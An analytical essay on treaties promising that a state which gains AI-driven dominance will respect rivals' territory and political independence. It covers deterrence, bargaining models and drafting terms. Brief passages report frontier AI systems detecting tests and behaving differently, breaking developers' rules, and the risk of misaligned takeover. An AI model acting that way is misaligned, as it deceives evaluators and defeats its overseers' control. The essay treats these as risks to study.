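# Guaranteeing the autonomy of rival governments once one AI system dominates

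## The situation an autonomy settlement is meant for

An autonomy settlement is an agreement that whoever gains dominance through artificial intelligence (AI) will leave other governments' territory, political systems and values alone. Proposals for one start from a situation like this. An American project builds AI systems that do most of the work of designing their successors, and Chinese intelligence learns of it. Within a year the American systems are designing weapons and finding flaws in military networks faster than Chinese engineers can respond. China's remaining protections are its nuclear weapons, its large economy and whatever promises Washington has made. If the nuclear weapons no longer deter an attack, China has to rely almost entirely on those promises.

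In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival for simplicity. He says the same logic applies to any such pair, and that Russia may have even more to fear because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

### Terms

Transformative AI means AI able to change economic and military power at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Much of the literature uses narrower terms. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than that.

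A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals that lets its holder, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes it, secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the exact phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state that could win any war this year but expects its rival to catch up within five years does not have a decisive strategic advantage in this sense. A state that does have one might still lose some cities or forgo profitable trade if it set out to subdue a rival. Delaney reserves "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a lead that lets a state reach its goals with negligible losses to itself.

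The leading state has, or is about to have, the dominant AI system, and its rivals are the trailing states. Patell and Guest call the worst use of dominance, undermining another country's survival, "trampling". An autonomy settlement covers values and political systems as well as survival, so it rules out both trampling and lesser interference.

### How one state could come to dominate

The usual account begins when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. Each generation then helps to build the next, and progress may feed on itself in what many writers call an intelligence explosion. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends they saw in early 2025, developers were multiplying the computing power behind their largest training runs by about 4.5 a year, better algorithms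 were cutting the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three a year, and techniques applied after training added perhaps another factor of three. Together these amount to more than a thirtyfold gain each year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share, but once AI labour rivals human labour, the total begins to grow at closer to the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. They expect progress to be fast in mathematics and computer science and slower wherever researchers need long or expensive experiments.

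A small lead then compounds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that automation makes AI research ten times faster and that one project automates six months before another. When the second project automates, it is still only six months behind on the calendar, but that gap now amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey, cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive for this reason. The example assumes that the trailing project cannot steal or copy the leader's work. It also shows why Delaney rejects the picture of a finishing line. Reaching superintelligence a week early confers nothing by itself, because the advantage comes from the gap in capabilities.

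A lead in AI must then become a lead in power. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes the whole strategy, a national project would by default automate AI development first and other technologies afterwards. Those who expect dominance describe several things the leader might do with that technology:

- build new weapons, or defences that make a rival's weapons useless;
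- attack a rival's computer networks, perhaps including those it needs for nuclear retaliation;
- run influence operations far more persuasive than any human campaign;
- simply outgrow everyone else.

The last route is faster economic growth, without any attack. If two economies started equal and one grew at 30% a year while the other grew at 5%, the first would be more than eight times the size of the second after ten years. These growth rates are hypothetical, and Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that growth alone would be enough. If AI spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, the state that led its development might not gain a decisive military advantage.

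### Doubts about a disarming strike

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to one state dominating its rivals. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leading state must reduce the harm it expects from retaliation (roughly, the chance that the rival's weapons survive times the damage they would do) to a level it finds acceptable. Patell and Guest think this requires meeting a set of demanding technical conditions, and they report that Coates, in a forthcoming study, finds a decisive strategic advantage unlikely for that reason.

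Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written on the subject for *Foreign Affairs*, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on technologically stronger states. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their argument, a first strike that is 95% effective does not change the stakes, because the remaining 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal (30 warheads out of a hypothetical 600) could still do vast damage.

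An attacker would also have to succeed at several tasks at once, which lowers its overall chance of success. Pimpale (2026) lists them in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. The attacker must defeat launch on warning, the policy of firing back on sensor data before a warhead lands. It must find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, destroy every silo, intercept whatever the defender still fires, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. If it had an independent 90% chance at each of the first four tasks (defeating launch on warning and destroying the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos), it would complete all four about two times in three. The rest of the time, it would have to rely on missile defence to intercept what the defender fired.

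The fullest statement of this scepticism is a chapter by the political scientist James Fearon in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that the defender has easy countermeasures even without AGI. It can cut its command systems off from outside networks, choose among plans at random, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities if missiles stop working. The attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike, a single event with thousands of parts, and no simulation can show that it would work. Better weapons would also take time to manufacture and bring into military use. Goldstein and Salib, writing for Lawfare, add that even the best sensors face a physical limit, because seawater carries little usable information about a submarine's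 engine noise.

Pimpale disagrees. He argues that deterrence has held because meeting all the requirements was too expensive. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defender has to outspend the attacker. AI could automate the engineering and reverse the ratio, and he thinks that by the mid-2030s it could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. His own figures do not quite support this. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the $100,000 interceptor in his example needs a hundredfold fall. At the two launch companies whose accounts he examines, production takes 31% to 51% of spending, so even free research and administration would cut total costs by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and assembly.

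His argument about detection is harder to dismiss. Radar satellites can, in some conditions, detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers of certain frequencies can reach about 200 metres down in clear weather. Tracking a submarine would still require more capable underwater drones than today's. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI speeding up undersea sensing research tenfold by 2030. In that scenario, by 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, sensing would be fifty years ahead of what planners expected at the end of that submarine's life.

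How much weight these possibilities deserve depends on what one assumes superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare humans who speculate about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies, in effect, that if superintelligence is assumed capable of anything, no policy makes sense, including racing. The evidence so far suggests that a reliable disarming strike on the United States, Russia or China is unlikely for some years, but nobody can rule one out after an intelligence explosion.

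Whichever side is right, the deterrence argument has two limits that matter for a settlement. It covers only states with nuclear weapons, which most governments lack. Deterrence also protects a state's territory better than its politics. Fearon himself expects AGI to make mass subversion easier, and a government can hardly threaten nuclear war over propaganda it may be unable to trace.

### The present lead

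The United States and China lead AI development, with the United States ahead, but neither is close to a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest credit the United States with several advantages that could compound. An important one is computing power, and Delaney suggests that China's shortage of it might keep China from competing even if it had the same models. But he also doubts that American projects can keep their secrets. If Chinese agents could still steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never gain a large lead. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the present gap is partly China's choice.

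Gaps in test scores between rival AI systems are a poor guide to whether one side will dominate. Intelligence services can count missiles and aircraft, but AI tests are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Even a perfect test of two public models would leave out anything the developers have not released. Nor would it show how much each side's research would speed up once automated, or how long each side's armed forces would take to turn a better model into a working weapon.

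### Why fear of dominance is dangerous even if dominance is impossible

Leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that even if a disarming strike is a technical fantasy, fear that a rival is close to achieving one could prompt an attack. Delaney thinks nuclear deterrence may well survive superintelligence, but he estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States developed superintelligence alone. If China did expect that, he estimates about a 60% chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by six months or more. Together, these imply a roughly 42% chance that China would both expect disempowerment and do that much damage. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how someone can doubt that dominance is achievable and still worry a great deal about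 the reaction to it.

The gravest reaction is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would happen. Politicians tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think such a gamble more likely if a rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a crisis. Experts differ widely on how likely preventive war is overall.

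A frightened government may also race recklessly. Patell and Guest mention this danger, and Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) treat an all-out race, driven by the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage, as a serious security risk. Sarah Kreps partly disagrees. She thinks the danger lies in a long period when nobody knows what rivals have, and that a faster, more open race might be steadier. Pimpale expects larger arsenals, shorter decision times, and heavier reliance on launch on warning well before anyone could build the systems he describes.

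Patell and Guest list three things that a trailing state may be unsure of: whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the leader is on track to get one, and whether the leader would then use it to trample others. A settlement can reduce this fear only by changing the third. Suppose officials give each of the three a probability of one half, assuming the ones before it are true. They would then see a one-in-eight chance of being trampled. If a credible promise lowered the third probability to one in ten, the overall chance would fall to one in forty, even with the first two unchanged.

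### Control of the AI system

All of this assumes that the leading government controls its AI. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as a danger separate from defeat and war. An AI system whose goals differed from its makers' might harm people as a side effect of pursuing those goals, and there is already evidence of AI systems breaking rules their developers wrote to constrain them. Delaney observes that, for China, a takeover by a misaligned American system would be no better than American dominance.

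An autonomy settlement does not address that danger. It is a promise between governments, and a government cannot keep a promise about a system it does not control. The settlement therefore requires technical work to make AI systems do what their developers intend. That work cannot replace the settlement, because a perfectly obedient system would also carry out an order to overthrow a foreign government.

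## Whether both sides gain, and when the deal must be made

Under an autonomy settlement, a government that may soon dominate the world would give up part of what dominance would bring. It might agree mainly because it does not yet know whether it will be the one that dominates. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could bind themselves to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever of them reached superintelligence first. A state with a 20% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20% of later power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Its rival should likewise prefer a guaranteed 80% to a 20% risk of ending up with nothing. The deal must be made before the race is over, because afterwards the winner no longer needs protection against losing and has no reason to give anything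 up for it.

Insurance depends on uncertainty in the same way. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy agreed while the house is intact, but not from one agreed after lightning has struck it. Moorhouse makes this comparison in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, and concludes that states must make such deals early or not at all.

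### A numerical example

Suppose that, without a deal, either the United States or China is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and both governments agree that the odds are even. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Under the proposed deal, each would get 5,000 whatever happened.

Whether a certain 5,000 beats an even chance of 10,000 depends on how much a government values extra resources when it already has a lot. Moorhouse assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every tenfold increase is worth the same, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale losing is worth 0, winning is worth 4, and an even chance of each is worth 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. Either government should therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100, and an even split gives each of them fifty times that.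 Together they need only 200 of the 10,000 units to be as well off as they would be gambling, so a deal leaves a joint gain of 9,800 units, which they can divide however they like.

The same method works for any odds. If a state's chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 4p to it, as much as getting 10^(4p) units for certain. The smallest share of the 10,000 units it should accept is therefore 10^(4p)/10,000, or 10^(4(p−1)).

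| Leading state's chance of winning | Smallest share it should accept | Smallest share the trailing state should accept | Joint gain (units out of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% | 9,800 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 0.1% | 8,990 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 0.025% | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 63% | 0.016% | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 0.011% | 879 |

Some deal benefits both sides unless one is certain to win, but its terms become more lopsided as the odds do. An even split is worth about 3.7 on the utility scale, and gambling is worth 4p to the leading state, where p is its probability of winning. The leading state prefers to gamble once p exceeds about 0.92, so both sides would accept an even split only if each had a probability of winning between about 0.08 and 0.92.

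In this model, an autonomy settlement can benefit both sides even if the winner gives up very little. Suppose the winner promises only to leave the loser with the 10 units it has today, and keeps the other 9,990. At even odds, that raises the value of each side's prospects from 100 units to about 316. A state with a 90% chance of winning also gains, from about 3,980 units to about 5,010, because it still has a 10% chance of losing. The promise remains worth making until a state is more than 99.9% sure of winning. Equal sharing offers much larger gains at even odds, but a state that grows more confident of winning will refuse it well before it has reason to refuse the narrower promise.

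### How much delay costs

Forethought's article also argues that the expected joint gain shrinks over time, whatever the odds are now. If both governments are rational and share the same information, their best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds. The odds may move either way, but the joint gain falls more when they become more lopsided than it rises when they become more even. Suppose the leading state's chance is 0.8 and is equally likely to move soon to 0.7 or 0.9. The joint gain is about 8,410 units now and will be about 9,350 or 6,020 after the move, for an average of roughly 7,690.

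The leading state may still want to wait, because its bargaining position improves over time on average. Moorhouse replies that the trailing state can offer the leading state a larger share now, and that both can gain by settling immediately.

That is correct within the model, but the shrinking joint gain overstates the loss from a short delay. A deal signed later still divides the same 10,000 units, and the two governments lose only certainty about the terms. Suppose they start at even odds, wait until one of them is a 90% favourite, and then divide the joint gain equally. The favourite gets about 6,990 units and the other about 3,010. At the start, when neither knows which it will be, this prospect is worth about 4,590 units for certain, only 8% less than signing at once. Most of the loss comes after that point. If they wait until the odds are 99 to 1, the favourite gets about 9,560 and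 the other 440, and the prospect is worth only about 2,050.

Governments probably cannot reliably foresee when one side is about to dominate, because tests of AI systems are a poor guide to who will. With reliable warning, they could spend some time getting the terms right. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. A government that waits until its rival is clearly about to win may have no time left to negotiate a treaty.

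### What the result depends on

The gain in the example comes almost entirely from the assumption about utility. If governments valued every unit equally, there would be no joint gain at any odds. An even chance of winning 10,000 units would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an even split would give them. Square-root utility, which Forethought uses in a smaller warm-up example, falls between equal valuation and the assumption used here. Under it, an even chance of winning is worth about 2,550 units, and the joint gain at even odds is about 4,900 instead of 9,800. An even split then benefits both sides only if each side's chance of winning is between about 0.30 and 0.70.

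There are reasons to expect that a government facing superintelligence would value each additional gain in resources less than the last, although nobody has measured this. Delaney counts China as nearly disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or the country stops being a great power. A leadership facing either outcome has much more to lose from it than to gain from winning the largest possible share of resources. Diminishing returns are less likely for leaders with an open-ended mission, such as spreading their system as widely as possible. They may regard twice the resources as twice as good, however much they already have.

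Moorhouse also assumes that the loser is left with almost nothing, which is questionable given the doubts about decisive strategic advantage. Suppose nuclear weapons or stolen technology let the loser keep 1,000 of the 10,000 units. An even gamble would then be worth 3,000 to each side, the joint gain would fall to 4,000, and both would accept an even split only if each side's chance of winning were between about 0.27 and 0.73. Delaney expects China to keep much of its position if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. So the settlement is most valuable when one side could crush the other, and a government that thinks this impossible has less reason to sign.

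Each government may also think it is the likely winner. Rendall and colleagues warn that rivals will probably read the balance of AI power differently, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. They quote President Trump's claim that the United States leads everyone "and will continue to do so". Under logarithmic utility, a deal is still possible when both sides are quite overconfident. If each puts its own chance of winning at 90%, each demands 40% of the total, so both demands can be met. If the two are equally confident, agreement becomes impossible only when each puts its chance above about 92%. A deal can also fail when just one side is extremely confident. A side that puts its chance at 99% demands 91% of the total, and a rival that puts its own at 75% demands 10%, which together exceed the total. Under square-root utility,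 two equally confident sides can no longer agree once each puts its chance above about 70%. Moderate overconfidence could therefore block a deal between governments that are only mildly averse to risk.

Rank is a harder problem, because a larger total to divide does not let two leaders who both want above all to be first get their wish. Suppose such a leader values dominance at 1, subordination at 0 and parity somewhere in between. At even odds of winning, an even split is attractive to that leader only if parity is worth more than one half. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggests that he might value parity at less than that, though a slogan is weak evidence of what a president would accept in a negotiation. Ideology can be an even harder problem, since a government that regards its rival's system as evil may count anything the rival receives as a loss.

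The example also leaves out the chance that the winner breaks its word. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Forethought's newsletter summary of the article, objected that stronger parties have often broken their agreements. Moorhouse accepts that a state confident of taking everything would have a strong reason to defect. He proposes several ways to enforce a deal and is "more hopeful than not" that one is possible, but adds that a deal can be worth signing even if it might not hold.

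How reliable the winner's promise must be depends on what happens if it is broken. If both sides then returned to the original gamble, any chance of success would be a gain. But a state that trusted the deal might have stopped competing, and betrayal would then leave it with 1 unit. At even odds, such a state should sign for an even split only if it thinks the winner is at least 54% likely to keep its word. A state with a 20% chance of winning needs a likelihood of only 22%, because it has less to lose by giving up the race. A state should therefore be willing to accept a more doubtful promise the further behind it falls.

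### Gains that do not depend on uncertainty

If the leading state is 99% sure to win, the argument from uncertainty gives it little reason to share. It still has reason to reassure its rival, to avoid being attacked. Patell and Guest answer the complaint that reassurance is an undue concession by arguing that it serves American interests, because a preventive war with a major power would be extremely costly even if the United States were likely to win. They add that at some points in the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

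Suppose, for illustration, that without a deal there is a 10% chance of a war that leaves each side with 1 unit, and that a deal removes this chance. The smallest share that a 99% favourite should accept then falls from 91% to about 37%. It falls only if the trailing state's threat is real, and the likelihood of preventive war is disputed. A government that is sure its rival will not attack has no such reason to accept a smaller share.

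The example also omits the danger of losing control of the AI system. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman treat war, loss of control and the concentration of power as successive barriers that a state must get past to "win". They conclude that informed and rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If Moorhouse's example included that risk, and catastrophe left both sides with nothing, an agreement that avoided it would gain the two governments about 1,500 units between them, even if they valued every unit equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about cooperation in general, that a smaller share of a future that goes well can be worth more than the expected winnings from a contest.

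An autonomy settlement does not stop the race by itself, however, because both sides may promise to spare the loser and still hurry to win. The model by Roussel and colleagues helps show when the promise might slow them down. Two states choose whether to race or pause based on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners on safety can then decide who wins. In Moorhouse's example, the gain from a deal is also largest at that point.

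These results are compatible because Moorhouse calculates what a binding deal would be worth, while Roussel and colleagues calculate what states would do without one. Near parity, a deal is worth the most, but each state is also least willing to slow down while diplomats negotiate it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. An autonomy settlement credible to both sides would reduce that advantage, since the loser would keep more. It could therefore make a pause easier to agree, and could also protect the loser if nobody paused.

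### The case against signing early

Even a deal that everyone kept might be a bad one, because governments would be settling the distribution of power for generations before they understood what they were distributing. Moorhouse treats this as the main objection and separates two kinds of regret. Whoever would have won the race will wish afterwards that it had not signed, but that doesn't show that signing was a mistake, just as a homeowner whose house never burned down was not wrong to buy insurance. The serious case is a government that realises its reasoning was wrong from the start, given what it could have known.

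Forethought's article cites Russia's privatisation in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of national wealth, but most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares. They sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with enormous wealth. A trailing state could make a similar mistake by accepting a treaty that protected its land and factories but left out resources in space, which might later turn out to hold most of the wealth.

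Without a deal, a state that later gains a decisive strategic advantage can settle the distribution alone. Moorhouse argues that a future with at least two independent systems leaves room for comparison and trade between different values, which a single autocrat could rule out. In a comment on the forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), OscarD worries that a lasting division would bring its own dangers, including war, threats and wasteful competition for resources in space. He would prefer the two countries to build one system jointly. Each presumably believes its own values are right, so each might expect a fair process of moral reflection to confirm them. He concedes that this is far outside current political debate.

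Moorhouse proposes several safeguards against unwise deals, though he designed some of them for contracts between individuals and they work differently between states.

He suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, for instance to 10%. A similar cap would suit governments well. If the winner owed the loser only 1,000 of the 10,000 units, each side's prospects at even odds would still be worth 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split. Under logarithmic utility, most of the gain comes from the first few percent, so a modest deal sacrifices less of the benefit than it appears to.

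Courts can already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake. Moorhouse would allow broader grounds, and the parties might agree in advance that a future AI model could cancel a deal it judged badly conceived. Between states, the winner would have the strongest motive to claim that the deal had been a mistake. Such a cancellation clause might be safer if the winner needed the loser's consent to use it, but it would then do little for a winner that really had misjudged the terms.

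**Expiry dates.** The initial deal could cover only resources likely to be useful within about twenty years, with a promise to negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. Moorhouse thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible. But if one side is much stronger when the deal expires, the new terms will reflect its strength. Both sides might therefore race to be ahead on that date, and the original deal could break down. An expiry date makes more sense if dominance is likely to be temporary. As Patell and Guest observe, a trailing state that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

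Owen Cotton-Barratt extends the idea of voiding clauses in a comment on the post by Forethought and finm. He suggests that if governments can build mechanisms for escaping bad deals, they could use them for the whole agreement, settling only the general principles of exchange now and trusting wiser actors in the future to interpret them fairly. He doubts that anyone has yet explored more than a small part of the possible deals, and he expects wise ones to look quite different from Moorhouse's examples. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that some agents might compensate the losers afterwards without having agreed to anything in detail. The commenter still sees a use for explicit deals between parties that do not reason this way, because they could reduce conflict.

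Leaving the terms open answers the objection that today's leaders know too little to set them. But it also gives a lot of power to whoever interprets the principles later, and if the leading state has won by then, its own officials or AI systems may do the interpreting. The danger is much smaller for the sharing of gains, where an honest mistake would deprive one side of part of a very large total, than for territory and political independence, where a winner that could redefine "sovereignty" would have promised almost nothing. Governments could leave the division of future wealth to their successors, but they would have to write the protection of each other's autonomy precisely and in advance.

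## What the guarantee should say

The drafters must first decide who the promise is made to. "China", for example, can mean the people who now govern it, the state as a legal body, or its population, and a promise to one of these can harm another.

### Government, state or people

A ruling party would want the guarantee to name the government in office. Its fear might lead to a preventive war, and if China would be nearly disempowered once the Communist Party lost power, as Delaney thinks, secure borders alone will not reassure the party. But a government can also fall to its own citizens, so a leading state that has promised a particular government's survival may have to turn away dissidents who ask for help, or even help put down a revolt. AI makes this worse, because a government that can watch every citizen and automate its police may have little to fear except foreign intervention. Friedman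 points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI could further concentrate power in China's Party-state. Naming the government also makes little sense for a democracy, where voters can replace it every few years.

The UN Charter offers language for a promise to the state instead. In the United Nations' *Chapter I*, Article 2(1) gives all members "sovereign equality", and Article 2(4) forbids them to threaten or use force against the "territorial integrity or political independence of any state". A state outlives its governments, so a promise to it doesn't require keeping the present rulers in power, and it still holds after they go. The rulers will see a gap here, because the leading state could finance a crowd that brings them down and then answer that the state is unharmed. The General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, in extracts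 published by the German Federal Foreign Office, closes part of this gap by forbidding states to organise, finance or incite armed or subversive activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another state's regime.

Promising autonomy to the people would prevent a puppet government installed by the leading state from giving away their rights. But a population cannot sign or object to anything as a body, so somebody has to declare what it wants. The leading state might ask its AI system to predict the result of a free election and then remove the government in the people's name. Existing texts do not settle whether autonomy belongs to states or peoples. A 1965 declaration reproduced by UN Documents gives every state the right to choose its political system, but its next paragraph gives peoples a right to self-determination, to be exercised with "absolute respect for human rights". Outsiders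 could find almost any government in breach of that condition.

The best compromise is probably to promise the state that no outsider will remove or choose its government, without promising to protect that government from its own citizens. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the main rules about treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent. (FCDO (1980), the British foreign ministry's copy, has the full text.) A government installed by the leading state could therefore consent to end the guarantee. The settlement should give the population the power to decide, by a popular vote with neutral observers, before any state gives up its protection.

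### What is protected, and from what

Borders are the easiest to protect because the parties can attach maps to the guarantee. Political systems are harder, and values are the hardest. A population's values change through films, trade and travel whatever governments do, so nobody can promise that they will stay the same. But a government can promise not to use particular means to change them, so the guarantee should list the means it forbids.

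The guarantee has to prohibit much more than invasion. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build superintelligence might disarm other powers without bloodshed, steer their governments without military force, sabotage their AI projects, or seize resources in space and keep everyone else out. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter mainly covers force. Article 2(7) restrains the United Nations itself and not its members, so a drafter who borrows it must rewrite it to bind states. People often misquote it as a general ban on interference in domestic affairs. The 1970 declaration is broader and condemns "all other forms of interference" with a state's political, economic and cultural elements, but it does not define those forms.

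| Means | What the Charter and the 1970 declaration cover | What the settlement should add |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | The threat or use of force | Attacks by machines alone, and strikes that disable weapons without killing anyone |
| Covert action | Support for violent overthrow | Bribery, blackmail and other non-violent plots |
| Cyber operations | Only the general ban on interference | Disabling or taking over military, government, power and banking networks |
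| AI-driven persuasion | Only the general ban on interference | Messages that hide their origin, and campaigns a foreign state tailors to individual citizens |
| Economic strangulation | Interference with a state's "economic elements" | Blockades, and pressure on other countries to stop trading |

American law already has a usable definition of covert action. Patell and Guest quote it as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. It includes non-violent influence, which the 1970 declaration's wording on violent overthrow does not cover. The settlement should not ban ordinary spying. Every major power spies, so a ban would be broken immediately, and spying helps each side see whether the other is keeping its word.

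The guarantee needs a similar line between permitted and forbidden economic pressure. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so Beijing could claim a breach as soon as the treaty took effect if the text simply forbade "economic coercion." If the text allowed all trade restrictions, the leading state could legally starve a rival. A better rule would let each state refuse to sell its own goods but forbid it to stop others from selling theirs. Food and medicine might need stronger protection, especially if the leading state came to make most of the world's supply.

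The guarantee should say whether it counts as a breach if the leading state simply grows until its rival no longer matters. Patell and Guest suggest that outgrowing rivals would be better for the United States than ruling over them as a tyrant. A ban on growth would also turn the settlement into an agreement to preserve a balance of power, which is much harder to accept. But the trailing state has a fair complaint, because a much richer rival could outbid it for engineers, minerals and allies without violating its borders.

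The guarantee should probably let the leading state grow but not shut others out. The leading state could mine an asteroid, for example, but not stop the trailing state from reaching another one. It could keep its best AI models to itself, but not require the trailing state to adopt a new constitution in exchange for medicine. Missile defence is the hardest case, because a shield harms nobody by itself but can leave the trailing state with no protection except the leading state's promise. Forethought notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited such defences to keep both sides vulnerable. The guarantee could do the same, or it could allow defences and openly accept that deterrence may disappear.

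### Who has to keep the promise

The guarantee should make each government answer for everything its companies do, including what it did not order. Treaties bind states, but American companies build the leading AI systems. Patell and Guest respond to this gap by arguing that the government could buy dangerous capabilities from those companies or become much more closely tied to them. They add that rivals may assume close ties even where none exist, citing Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power. If an American company interfered in Chinese politics on its own initiative, Beijing would probably not believe that Washington had no part in it. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports holding governments responsible, because it bars a state from using its domestic law to excuse a breach.

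A company might also become too strong for its government to control. Forethought thinks this is less likely than a government-led project dominating the world, because governments start with far more force and can step in. If it did happen, the treaty would bind a government that no longer held the power. Before the systems exist, each signatory should therefore pass a law placing the same duties on AI developers and the people who run them.

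A developer can write the terms of a settlement into its AI system's model specification, the document stating how the system should behave. But Forethought expects that, by default, a project's governing board would have the last word whenever the document was unclear or the board wanted to change it. The rival government would then depend on the board's goodwill. The settlement should therefore bind the board and its successors, and treat a secret change to the relevant terms as a breach.

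The guarantee also should not name a particular model, because AI systems help to build their successors and the named model might be obsolete within months. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the guarantee. They warn that this could make it harder to correct an AI system's goals after a mistake, and that others could use the same technique to lock in bad principles. It would be safer to bar developers from using a successor until it meets the same terms. The guarantee should also cover inventions, because a swarm of drones designed by a superintelligent system is dangerous even if ordinary software flies it.

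### Exceptions, and how each becomes a pretext

A leading state is unlikely to promise never to intervene, whatever its rival does. It will probably ask for a few exceptions, and each one gives it a reason to intervene.

The leading state will most want an exception for any rival that is building a dominant system of its own. Otherwise, it would be protecting a project that might later overthrow it. But that exception could let it use any large data centre to justify an attack, so the parties could set a measurable limit. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a draft treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence, with thresholds above which the parties would monitor or prohibit training runs. A fixed threshold is difficult to set because better algorithms and hardware make dangerous systems easier to train over time, so the draft also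 proposes limits on some research.

An autonomy settlement that copied these limits would let the leading state police its rival's laboratories and would make the leader's dominance permanent. The trailing state might accept that in return for large benefits. If it does, it should insist that the exception permits only action against the offending project, such as shutting down a data centre after an inspection, and never a change of government.

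The United States, Russia and China all have nuclear weapons, so a loosely worded exception for weapons of mass destruction would let the leading state disarm the rivals it had promised to leave alone. The text would have to exempt existing arsenals and say whether their owners may replace or improve them. If a new warhead counts as a new weapon, routine maintenance would give the leading state a reason to attack. An exception for biological weapons is easier to justify because no state should need them, but the leading state could still present a vaccine laboratory as a weapons laboratory.

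The case for an atrocity exception is strong. If a government began killing a minority, the dominant state might be able to stop it easily, and a treaty that required it to stand aside would be hard to defend. But the dominant state could stretch the word "atrocity" to cover prisons, a famine, or the suppression of a revolt that its own agents had started. Forethought's note on world government counts digital minds among the beings with moral status that no government represents. If that view spread, the dominant state might accuse a rival of atrocities against the rival's own AI systems. A narrow exception would cover only large-scale killing, and it would allow the dominant state to stop the killing and get people out but not to install a new government.

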